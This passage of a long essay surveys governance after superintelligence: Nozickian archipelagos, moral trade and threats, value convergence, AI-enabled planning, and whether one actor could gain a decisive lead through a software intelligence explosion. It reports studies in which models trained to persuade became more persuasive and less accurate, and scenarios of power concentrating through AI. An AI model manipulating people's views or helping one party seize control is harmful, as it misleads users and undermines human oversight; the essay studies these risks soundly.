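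Ideas could be weapons too. Ramsahoye worries that AI could help people design ideas that spread through a population like a virus, or propaganda that exploits each person's weaknesses. He sorts the possible outcomes by how well communities preserve their own cultures and how easily people and information cross their borders:

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong local cultures** | Cultures survive, but their members cannot leave | Meta-utopia |
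| **Weak local cultures** | Cultures decay, and nothing from outside revives them | One culture replaces all the others |

In his part of the article, Aaron Aggarwal argues that the same measures that protect a culture also trap its members. Filtering information keeps out manipulation, but it also keeps out news of better places to live. The top layer would need to block manipulation and let honest persuasion through, but communities disagree about which is which. For example, a missionary may think he is saving people while their neighbours think he is deceiving them.

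Ramsahoye wants to contain cultures that try to spread everywhere. If defences against their influence proved too weak, he thinks the other cultures would have to exclude or even eliminate them. An authority that did this would no longer be thin.

### Protecting the right to leave

Children cannot choose a community until they know that others exist. Nozick accepted that somebody must tell them, but he did not work out how. Alexander's compulsory class is one answer, although a sect that believes learning about other faiths endangers the soul would see it as an attack.

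Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* proposes letting badly educated children sue their parents once they grow up. It expects few such cases because a community has to trade for things like medical care, so its children would learn useful skills and hear news of the outside world. This argument is much weaker after AGI. A community whose machines supplied everything would not need to trade or teach its children a skill, and children who grew up without hearing of the courts would not sue.

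Adults may also want to give up the right to leave. Suppose someone joins a religious order, vows to stay for life, and asks the order to hold her to it. Nozick thought a free system would even let a person sell himself into slavery. In Alexander's fantasy, UniGov burns down any city that uses the slightest coercion to keep someone in. Ramsahoye would require every community to respect freedom of exit and entry, and would intervene without violence against communities that trapped their members. An authority that enforces the vow holds her to it even after she changes her mind, but refusing to enforce such vows makes some ways of life impossible.

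The authority would also have to decide the terms of leaving, such as whether someone who quits a commune may take a share of its property. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas objects to giving a state this kind of power. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he also thinks even a minimal state's taxes might destroy communities that produce little surplus, and he prefers anarchy as a setting for Nozick's utopia.

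A community could avoid all these disputes by creating members who never want to leave. Ramsahoye mentions this possibility, and in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine digital minds that willingly serve others, enjoy it, and never complain. Members like these would not visit UniGov's embassies, however many it opened. The option to leave protects people with bad lives only if they want to leave, and whoever designs a mind can remove that desire.

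The authority could ban such minds, but it would then need a standard for which desires a maker may give a new person. Human parents also try to raise children who love the life they were born into. A fairly modest standard would require every new mind to be able to want to leave, though this assumes that being able to question one's life is worth some loss of contentment.

### Dividing new resources

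Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that if superintelligence makes the world vastly richer, people may have less reason to fight over their share. In economics, a *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's "Paretotopia" is a future that comes close to this standard and that a wide range of people today would strongly prefer.

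Suppose two powers each own half of everything and value each doubling of their resources equally. When total resources grow, each can accept half of the new total or try to seize 90 percent. Suppose also that a failed attempt leaves a power with only what it has today.

| Growth in total resources | Gain from accepting half | Gain from seizing 90% | Chance of success that makes seizing worthwhile |
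|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.58 doublings | 1.43 doublings | Above 41% |
| 1,000 times | 9.97 doublings | 10.81 doublings | Above 92% |

The extra gain from seizing 90 percent is the same in both rows, about 0.85 doublings. But with thousandfold growth, a power that tries for it risks nearly ten doublings. Drexler thinks real people would care even less about the extra gain. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would want to reach $200,000 much more than they would want to receive $200 million instead of $100 million.

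Drexler accepts that abundance does less for people who want higher status than others or power over them. It also does little for anyone whose satisfaction rises in proportion to what they own. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of people who want galaxies as collector's items, for whom twice as many might be twice as good.

Somebody would still have to set the shares. Equal shares per person would reward whoever creates the most people, and equal shares per community would reward groups that split. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* notes that if the parties traded instead, each would typically gain in proportion to what it started with. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, thinks that bargains have to follow power, even if the result is unfair, because a strong party will not accept less than it expects to win by fighting. He adds that space would be easiest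 to divide before the first ships leave.

### Settling disputes and counting votes

An authority that guarantees the right to leave a community must first decide who counts as a person. Suppose a community keeps a thousand digital servants whom its neighbours regard as slaves. If the servants are persons, the authority must protect their right to leave, but if they are just software, the neighbours have no case. This would be harder to judge than a dispute over smoke drifting from one island to another, where a court can measure the damage.

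Ramsahoye suggests a parliament in which AI representatives argue for different cultures and help them reach agreement. But any parliament needs a rule for allocating votes, and citizens who can copy themselves make the familiar rules easy to exploit. A community of one million digital people that doubled every week would outnumber 8 billion humans in 13 weeks. Under one person, one vote, it could then change the rules for everybody. But the copies might all be real people with their own interests, so ignoring them would also be unfair.

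Giving each community one vote would not help much, because a group could split into a hundred communities, and the framework protects its right to found them. Fixed voting weights, like those Forethought suggests for its coalition, would prevent groups from gaining votes by splitting or making copies, but each person in a fast-growing population would have less and less say. Copies could instead divide the original's vote, so that a thousand of them get a thousandth each. Nobody would then make copies to win elections. But human parents do not lose part of their vote when they have a child, and after fifty years apart two copies might have little more in common than siblings do.

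A constitution could instead exempt the most important rights from voting, so that no majority could close a monastery. That would protect minorities better than any of these voting rules, as long as the majority did not appoint the judges who interpreted the constitution.

### How moral trade works

Communities might settle some of their disagreements by bargaining. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes trade that is possible because the parties hold different moral views. In his example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She gives 1 percent of her income to the poor, and in return he becomes a vegetarian. Each thinks the deal has made the world better.

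The gains can be much larger when one party is easy to satisfy. Suppose group A wants little more than a safe home for its way of life, while group B wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy people. If they fight, the winner takes all the resources. With a share r of all resources, A's satisfaction is r/(r + 0.001) and B's is r, so A needs only 0.1 percent to be half satisfied, while B needs 50 percent.

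| | A's satisfaction | B's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| A fight that each has an even chance of winning | About 0.50 on average | 0.50 on average |
| An equal split | About 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1% to A and 99% to B | About 0.91 | 0.99 |

Any split that gives A between 0.1 and 50 percent of resources is better for both than fighting. Weak groups can gain from a split as well. If A had one chance in a thousand of winning, its expected satisfaction from a fight would be about 0.001 and B's would be 0.999. Giving A 0.05 percent of resources would raise its satisfaction to about 0.33 and B's to 0.9995.

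Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar bargain on a larger scale. People with ordinary moral views would get the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, would get every other galaxy within reach. Some groups could share the same resources. For example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom might create people who are both blissful and wise.

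But sometimes the two sides have nothing to trade. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it. In his version they can compromise, because the ecologists care less about some animals, such as insects, than about others. Suppose instead that the ecologists value every part of nature equally and the welfarists abhor every part equally. If they preserve a share x of nature, the ecologists' satisfaction is x and the welfarists' is 1 − x. These always add up to 1, which is also the total the two sides can expect from a fight. A compromise spares them the damage of war, but any further gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

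Separate territories would not help the welfarists, because they object to the suffering wherever it happens. An archipelago works best for people who mainly care how they themselves live.

Even such opponents can trade if they both value something else. Ord describes two colleagues who plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

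Some parties would prefer a chance of getting everything to a guaranteed share. Tomasik gives the example of someone who believes that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this person only a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of getting all of it would give half on average.

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that opportunities for trade could shrink as people get richer. Once people have satisfied their easy wants, their remaining wants may grow in proportion to their resources, like group B's. Two groups with such wants usually have little to offer each other, so the timing of a bargain could matter a great deal. The voting rule could too, because a majority might ban something it mildly dislikes but a minority values highly.

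Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make contracts far more reliable, which would help with the first problem. The second is harder, because even Paul may not know what he would have done.

### How threats could destroy the gains

Bargaining also allows extortion. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he hands over the resources, she uses them for things he considers worthless. Either way, Bob would probably prefer a world in which Alice had never existed.

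A few such threats could outweigh a lot of successful trade. Suppose Bob thinks a unit of resources spent on cruelty does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on good lives does good. If 99 percent of resources went to good lives and 1 percent to carrying out threats, he would judge the total slightly worse than nothing, since 0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.01. The factor of 100 is invented, but many people think terrible suffering outweighs a larger amount of happiness.

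Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will converge on one correct morality, so they put more hope in trade between people with different views. They believe threats could take away most of the value of such a future, or even make it worse than extinction. They acknowledge that they have not studied threats deeply and that there is little public writing on them, partly because researchers fear that discussing threats could encourage people to make them.

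A top authority could outlaw threats, but it would have to distinguish them from offers. Ord notes that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start doing so in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Suppose a farmer asks for money to close a factory farm. This is an offer to give up a lawful business if animals have no moral standing, but a threat to keep harming them if they do. The authority could avoid ruling on animals' moral standing by asking whether he built the farm in order to be paid to close it, which reliable lie detection might reveal. But this test would not cover a farmer who started out honestly and later noticed how much his neighbours would pay.

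Moorhouse and MacAskill are also unsure whether all parties would agree to a law against threats, or whether it would last. Those who are good at making threats would lose the most from it.

### One authority and a liberal minimum

A minimal state covering the whole Earth would be a world government, and also a singleton if no community could challenge it. The communities under it could be communist, Catholic or libertarian, so the world would have one system of authority and many political philosophies. If the communities kept their own armies and could leave the union, the order would be multipolar even if they all followed Nozick's rules.

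Those rules favor liberalism over other philosophies. Alexander describes his Archipelago as liberalism taken up a level, where communities as well as individuals are free to live by their own values. Nozick later wrote that a society should use force only to uphold an "ethics of respect". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes this as a set of negative rights, meaning rights against interference. This doctrine is liberal, but it requires much less than most liberals would, since a community could do without elections, free speech or equality between men and women. Even so, a person's wish to leave overrides any claim her community has on her. People who believe that apostates lose their souls, or that everyone owes lifelong service to their clan, could live under the framework without thinking it fair.

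Ramsahoye suggests that even cultures that would like to convert the whole world might settle for a secure part of it. The philosopher John Rawls called an arrangement that people accept only because it serves their separate purposes a *modus vivendi*, as opposed to one they all support for moral reasons. Under a modus vivendi, a culture that became strong enough to break the deal would have a reason to do so, so the top layer would have to stay stronger than any alliance against it. It could use much less force if people came to believe in the right to leave for its own sake, but they would then all share at least part of one political philosophy.

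## The view that one political philosophy will prevail

Some people think societies will eventually organise themselves around a single philosophy, whether or not one government rules them all. In the twentieth century, many communists and many liberals expected that philosophy to be their own.

A political philosophy could prevail because its supporters persuade everyone else, because societies that follow it outgrow the others, or because rulers impose it. These routes often combine. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, that God had told him to prohibit polygamy. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of it. Even if the whole world came to sincerely hold one philosophy, that would not show that argument had persuaded people.

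A philosophy can also spread without changing anyone's mind. Suppose two groups start out equally rich, but one saves more, so its wealth grows by 5 percent a year while the other's grows by 3 percent. After 200 years the first group is 47 times as rich. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that altruists might gain influence this way, because they have more reason to save for other people's future and perhaps to have more children. But fanatics could benefit just as much from being patient, and 200 years is too long if people make the most important decisions soon after superintelligence arrives.

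### Liberal democracy

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *The End of History?* (1989), and in a book three years later, that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. He expected wars and coups to continue, but thought nobody could still claim that a rival ideology improved on it. One reason was that modern science pushes every country towards an industrial economy that needs educated people. The other was the desire for recognition, a Hegelian idea that Wendt applies to states. Fukuyama thought only liberal democracy recognises all citizens as equals.

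Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago. But they suggest that the spread of liberal values may have been partly luck. If Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, modern values might be much more authoritarian.

Superintelligence would weaken Fukuyama's economic argument for liberal democracy. If liberal societies prospered because free, educated people did valuable work, they would lose that advantage once machines did the work better. Rulers would also need their citizens less, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) raise a slower danger in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. People may put less effort into education if AI makes it less rewarding, and less educated populations tend to have less stable democracies.

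People would still want recognition if they lost their jobs, but they would have less power to insist on it. Fukuyama later accepted that technology could reopen the question. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he worried that biotechnology might change human nature, on which his argument depends.

### Planned economies and Hayek's argument

Communists have long hoped to replace markets with a plan. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises objected that without private owners, factories and machines would have no market prices, so planners couldn't tell where each was most useful. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself.

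Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that no board could have enough information. Much of the information that matters in an economy is local and short-lived, such as which lorry is returning half empty, and some of it is hard to put into words. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether AI changes this. In their model, a headquarters deals with local managers, who might each run one café in a chain. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could profit from that knowledge even if she broke with the chain. If headquarters owns all the cafés, it can coordinate them better, but each manager has less reason to learn what her neighbourhood likes.

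As long as the knowledge stays in her head, the model favours letting her own the café. This is Hayek's case. But suppose AI can record what she knows and pass it on. Let α be the fraction of the value of her extra effort that she could realise on her own, and let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies that value. If there are N cafés and headquarters can handle only K of them at once, central ownership is better whenever:

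λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, this gives:

| Cafés headquarters can handle | Central ownership is better if λ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

AI that processes more information raises K, so even a modest gain from coordination can justify central control. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might also win at lower values of λ.

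Retailers have already moved in this direction. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers chose what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today.

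But these companies plan inside a market. Walmart knows what a lorry costs because other firms also want lorries, and it learns of its mistakes when customers go elsewhere. The planner of a whole economy would have neither source of information, which was Mises's point. A superintelligent planner might work out better prices than any market does, but people under it would have no rival economy to compare theirs with.

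Hayek's point about knowledge also remains relevant. In *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, published in Khaleej Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu stresses that Hayek meant knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations and in knowing their own unusual tastes, though they expect this advantage to shrink. They also note that when everyone has AI, the machines create new situations for a planner to foresee. An AI that could have planned the economy of 1945 might therefore struggle to plan one full of similarly capable AIs.

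Even a complete answer to Hayek would remove only one objection to communism. A communist economy is supposed to belong to everyone and serve everyone's needs, but a capable planner could just as easily serve shareholders or a dictator. Abundance would make it cheaper to meet people's needs, but somebody would still have to decide what counted as a need and who got scarce goods such as beachfront houses.

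### Markets without a planner

AI might spread economic power instead. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb observes that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to copy. A café chain's head office knows about marketing and supply, while its branches often just follow a manual. If AI gave a café owner the head office's skills, she might not need the chain.

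Goldfarb also expects people to get access to AI quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and by late 2024 about 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. He thinks widespread access depends on competition among developers and on rules that permit open models. If a few companies controlled the models, those companies could cut off the small businesses that relied on them, just as they could cut off Drexler's services.

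He doubts that a model of how firms divide up decisions can support large conclusions about socialism. If it can, he says, the opposite case would equally support "a new era of entrepreneurial democratic capitalism". A libertarian would go further and leave almost everything to property and contract. Superintelligence might help by making contracts cheap to write and enforce, and by letting private firms provide services people now expect from governments.

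The harder problem for a libertarian order is that people who own nothing would have to live on charity or go without once nobody wants to buy their labour. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion, which yields $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return. After an enormous rise in wealth, the same share could support everyone comfortably. But the people who depended on it would have nothing to bargain with if the givers lost interest.

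Wide access to powerful AI also means wide access to weapons. Goldfarb lists cyberattacks and misinformation among the risks. A market order would seem much less libertarian if it had to monitor everyone for signs of bomb-making, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" example.

### Soft authoritarianism

Technology may instead favour governments that guide their citizens closely without ruling mainly by terror. Allenby made this case in *Cue the Network* (2021) by comparing China with the United States. He rated the two systems about equal at the time, though he called his ratings subjective and tentative, and he thought technological trends favoured China's.

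Allenby argued that open debate leaves a country vulnerable to disinformation, and that the checks and balances that improve decisions also slow them down. Pluralism also relies on individual citizens, whose opinions are becoming easier to manipulate. Authoritarian governments have long been weakened by officials who hide bad news from their superiors, but Allenby thought China's social credit system might fix this by sending information about ordinary life directly to the country's leaders.

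His description of that system is misleading. He wrote that it would give every citizen a numerical score, and that scores in many areas already determined, for example, who could board a train or join a dating site. China has no single national score. Much of the system concerns companies, and the best-known penalties come from blacklists, such as the one that keeps people who defy court judgments off planes and fast trains. Even with a complete system of scores, rulers might not learn what they wanted to know, since people who know the state is rating them have a reason to put on an act.

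Superintelligence could help authoritarian rulers by making surveillance much better, but it could also speed up democracy. If every citizen had an AI delegate of the kind Scott Alexander describes, the delegates might finish a long debate in seconds. Democracy could then avoid the slowness that weakens human parliaments and still be pluralistic.

Allenby expected regional networks of firms, states, tribes and religious communities, with Western values becoming the values of just one region. He did not predict that soft authoritarianism would take over the world, so his argument is better evidence against a universal liberal order than for a universal authoritarian one.

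### A society built to maximise welfare

A superintelligence might instead run society to produce as much wellbeing as possible. Utilitarians have wanted governments to aim at something like this since the eighteenth century, but no government has known how to measure wellbeing or had much power to shape it. A superintelligence might be able to do both.

It would also expose disagreements that hardly matter today. Someone who thinks welfare is pleasure and someone who thinks it is getting what you want both favour curing malaria. With enough technology, the first might want to fill the world with minds in constant bliss, while the second might see little value in such minds because they may barely want anything. Even two people who think welfare is pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill call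 such choices *free parameters*, and compare agreeing on them by chance to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

The results could differ greatly from ordinary morality. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the country would now have more than a billion people. On the total utilitarian view, the move to smaller families may therefore have caused an enormous loss of welfare. Few parents would accept this as a reason to have another child. A welfare-maximising government would probably have to impose its philosophy, redesign its citizens, or wait a long time for them to agree.

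### The case for moral convergence

People might come to agree without this pressure. Some readers of drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a nearly ideal world, because under the right conditions he would work out what is good and want to bring it about. If they are right, it matters much less who governs after superintelligence.

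Assadi sets out three possible reasons for expecting values to converge. One is that many moral disagreements may really be about facts. A socialist and a conservative may both want people to be prosperous and secure, but disagree about which policies achieve this. Better social science could then lead them to agree. This seems most promising for disputes like the one over minimum wages, where both sides make predictions, and less promising for a dispute about whether God forbids divorce.

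Another reason is that moral truths may exist independently of what anyone thinks, so that people discover them as they discover physics. Philosophers have agreed on few such truths, but Bostrom has suggested that this may be because human brains are bad at philosophy, and that even the most celebrated philosophers are barely capable of it. A superintelligence might find arguments that settle questions people have debated for millennia.

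The third does not require any such truths. People's preferences might agree once each person had corrected their mistakes and thought carefully about what they wanted. Assadi considers this possible but notes that there may be many ways to correct a person's preferences, with different results. Even a single method might produce different preferences in people who start with different values.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

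The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to turn the third idea into a goal for a superintelligence. He begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take A, but in a sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that a superintelligence work this out for everyone. It would ask what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act only where the resulting wishes agreed. The extrapolation can go wrong in three ways, which he names:

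- **Spread:** the AI cannot predict what someone would want.
- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict one another.
- **Distance:** the extrapolated wish is hard to explain to the person as they are now.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably be a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

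Yudkowsky saw that the idea would be dangerous if humans applied it. A politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests deserves no trust. An AI that could read Fred's mind might know his wishes better, but Fred would have no way to check. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to fail visibly and safely if people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate.

The proposal therefore doesn't assume that humanity would settle on one philosophy. If the only extrapolated wish people shared was that nobody should destroy the world, the AI would do little beyond preventing that, and people could go on disagreeing about everything else. Such an AI would resemble Bostrom's almost undetectable singleton. The result could also depend on the rules for weighing strong wishes against widely held ones, or for deciding when a person has reflected enough. Yudkowsky would let people's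 own wishes determine how they are extrapolated, but this still requires an initial rule for identifying those wishes.

### Why agreement might not come

Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free societies should expect disagreement. Reasonable people assess complicated evidence differently, give different weight to the same considerations, and judge from different experiences. He called these causes of disagreement the *burdens of judgement*. He concluded that people who are free to think for themselves will hold many religious and moral doctrines, and that only the oppressive use of state power could keep everyone loyal to one.

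Superintelligence would lighten some of these burdens more than others. It could make complicated evidence much easier to assess. But it could not give a nun and a soldier the same experiences, and it could tell them how to weigh mercy against loyalty only if there is a correct answer.

Rawls still thought citizens with different doctrines could agree on the basic rules of a liberal society, each for their own moral reasons. He called this an *overlapping consensus*. A Catholic and an atheist could both support a political philosophy that prevailed in this way without agreeing about God. So his account of disagreement is a much stronger argument against a world united by one religion or one complete theory of the good than against a world of liberal constitutions.

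Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people might learn the moral truth and not act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether sincerely believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it doesn't, everyone could accept the correct theory without changing how they act. If it does, people have a reason not to find out, much as some avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity.

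They expect the true morality, if there is one, to seem alien to most people. Even if people suspected that after years of reflection they would no longer see why their partner's interests should matter more than a stranger's, most would still buy their partner a birthday present. Others would ask their AI advisers only for help with the values they already had, as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

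If there are no independent moral truths, present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, since people have reflected so little. Two walkers who set off from the same spot in directions five degrees apart are less than a metre apart after ten metres, but nearly nine miles apart after 100 miles. People who can redesign their own minds may move much further from their current moral views, so small differences between them now could become large.

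Past moral progress may also be a poor guide to the future. Much of it happened because people who suffered from an injustice protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens and other livestock cannot do this, and farms now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. Digital minds could not do it either if their makers had trained them never to complain. Humanity might agree on a false view of such beings because nobody had spoken for them.

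### Evidence from surveys and AI models

Many twentieth-century scholars expected countries to adopt similar values as they became richer and more connected. Researchers can test this with the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world since 1981. Its data up to 2022 cover about 406,000 respondents in 76 countries that took part at least twice. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round.

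The largest changes concerned tolerance and obedience. From the first round of the survey to the last, the variation between countries rose by 141 percent on whether homosexuality could be justified and by 42 percent on whether it is important for children to learn obedience. Between each country's first survey and the latest results, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

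Wealth alone does not explain this. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both places became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew by half. Some divergence may therefore come from places changing at different speeds, and the gap could shrink if the leaders stop and the others catch up.

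The trend may also be ending. Among 33 countries with data from each of three decades, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not between the 2000s and the 2010s. Neighbouring countries have become more alike, so countries may be forming regional groups with similar values. Forty questions cannot cover everything people care about, and a newer round of the survey, dated 2024 to 2026, may show a different pattern.

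AI models seem more alike than countries are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to chatbots and found that models from different developers often give very similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most were variations on time as a river or a weaver. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between pairs of possible outcomes and found that larger models had more similar preferences.

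Agreement among AI models is weak evidence that intelligent minds converge on the truth. Developers train their models on much of the same text and tune them in similar ways, so the models could share mistakes. Agreement among ten such models is therefore closer to one independent judgment than to ten.

Models can also change people's political views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make models' claims less accurate. If billions of people took advice from a few similar models, their opinions might converge whether or not the advice was good.

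The survey measured what people believe given their current information and pressures, and the experiments measured how a conversation can change those beliefs. Neither shows what the same people would think if they were much better informed. A more relevant experiment would bring together people who disagree, give them accurate information and advisers trained in different ways, and measure whether their views moved closer. Even that experiment would cover only weeks or months of reflection, while those who hope for moral convergence often have in mind what people would believe after thousands of years of reflection.

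## Could one actor get far enough ahead?

A lead of a few months in AI does not give anyone the power to rule the world at today's pace of progress, but it might if progress were much faster. A lot depends on how growth changes once AI does most of the research, and on how much of the leader's work rivals can copy.

### How a constant lead in time can become a growing lead in power

When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. If both grow by 3 percent a year and one starts out 20 percent larger, it will still be 20 percent larger in a century. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson notes that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, so growth alone has not let the largest of them dominate the rest.

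AGI could change this. A country can't quickly turn extra output into extra people, but it could turn that output into robots and into chips that run more AI workers. More output would then mean more labour, which would produce still more output, so the growth rate would rise. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

In one simple model of accelerating growth, output rises in proportion to its own square, so that dY/dt = Y². The solution is Y = Y₀/(1 − Y₀t), where Y₀ is the starting level. Suppose the leader starts at 1.2 and the follower at 1.0:

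| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

The leader and the follower grow according to the same law, so the follower reaches every level exactly one-sixth of a time unit after the leader did. The gap between them widens because the leader grows by more in each successive sixth of a unit. If each side instead added the same amount every year, the same delay would matter less and less.

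In the formula, the leader's output becomes infinite at time 0.83, which no real economy could achieve. The leader would eventually reach some limit and stop accelerating, and the follower would reach the same limit one-sixth of a time unit later. The model therefore describes a temporary opportunity for the leader but doesn't show that the leader could use it.

### How fast software could improve itself

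Growth of this kind might appear first in AI software. A *software intelligence explosion* is an intelligence explosion in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, training methods and data using existing chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that it would not have to wait for new factories.

Fully automating AI research would not be enough to cause one, because good ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Economists describe this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the time each doubling takes changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1). With a first doubling of six months, the next ones would take:

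| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

Progress accelerates only if r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, is above 1. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how fast algorithms have improved as research effort has grown, and concluded that r could well be above 1.

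Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how far this could go. They assumed that handing AI research to machines would at first speed up software progress by 2 to 32 times. They also assumed that r would start between 0.4 and 3.6 and fall as software approached its limits, and that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching them. Drawing values at random from these ranges, they found about a 60 percent chance that AI would make more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in a year.

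The weakest assumption is the limit on how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. It rests on guesses from various people, which others then reviewed. In reply to a reader, one author conceded that the real uncertainty is much wider than the model allows, and that very dramatic intelligence explosions deserve more weight. Extending the range further down as well would add weight to explosions that end early.

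*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But AI researchers may be no better than anyone else at forecasting AI's effects on the whole economy.

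### Chips, experiments, factories and energy

A company with a million AI researchers would still have to split its chips between running the researchers and running their experiments. Suppose experiments take up 20 percent of a research team's time and AI can't shorten them. Even if AI made all the other work instant, the team would be only five times as productive. If experiments took half the team's time, it would be at most twice as productive.

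Eth and Davidson examine two such bottlenecks: training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. They think the explosion might happen anyway through workarounds, such as continuing to improve a model that has already been trained or learning more from smaller experiments. Nobody knows how far these methods would go, because human researchers have never had so much intellectual labor available relative to their supply of chips.

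Fields outside AI would speed up unevenly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the fastest progress in subjects that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. A leader could therefore design advanced weapons long before it had them, since someone would still have to mine the metal, build the factories and generate the power.

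These bottlenecks would also affect who shares in the gains. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) contrasts an explosion in software alone with a "full-stack" explosion, which also requires better chips and many more of them. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company, while a full-stack explosion would spread it across many countries and industries. For example, a leader that needs Dutch machines to make its chips has to offer the Dutch something or take the time to build replacements for the machines.

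### Leads in time and leads in ideas

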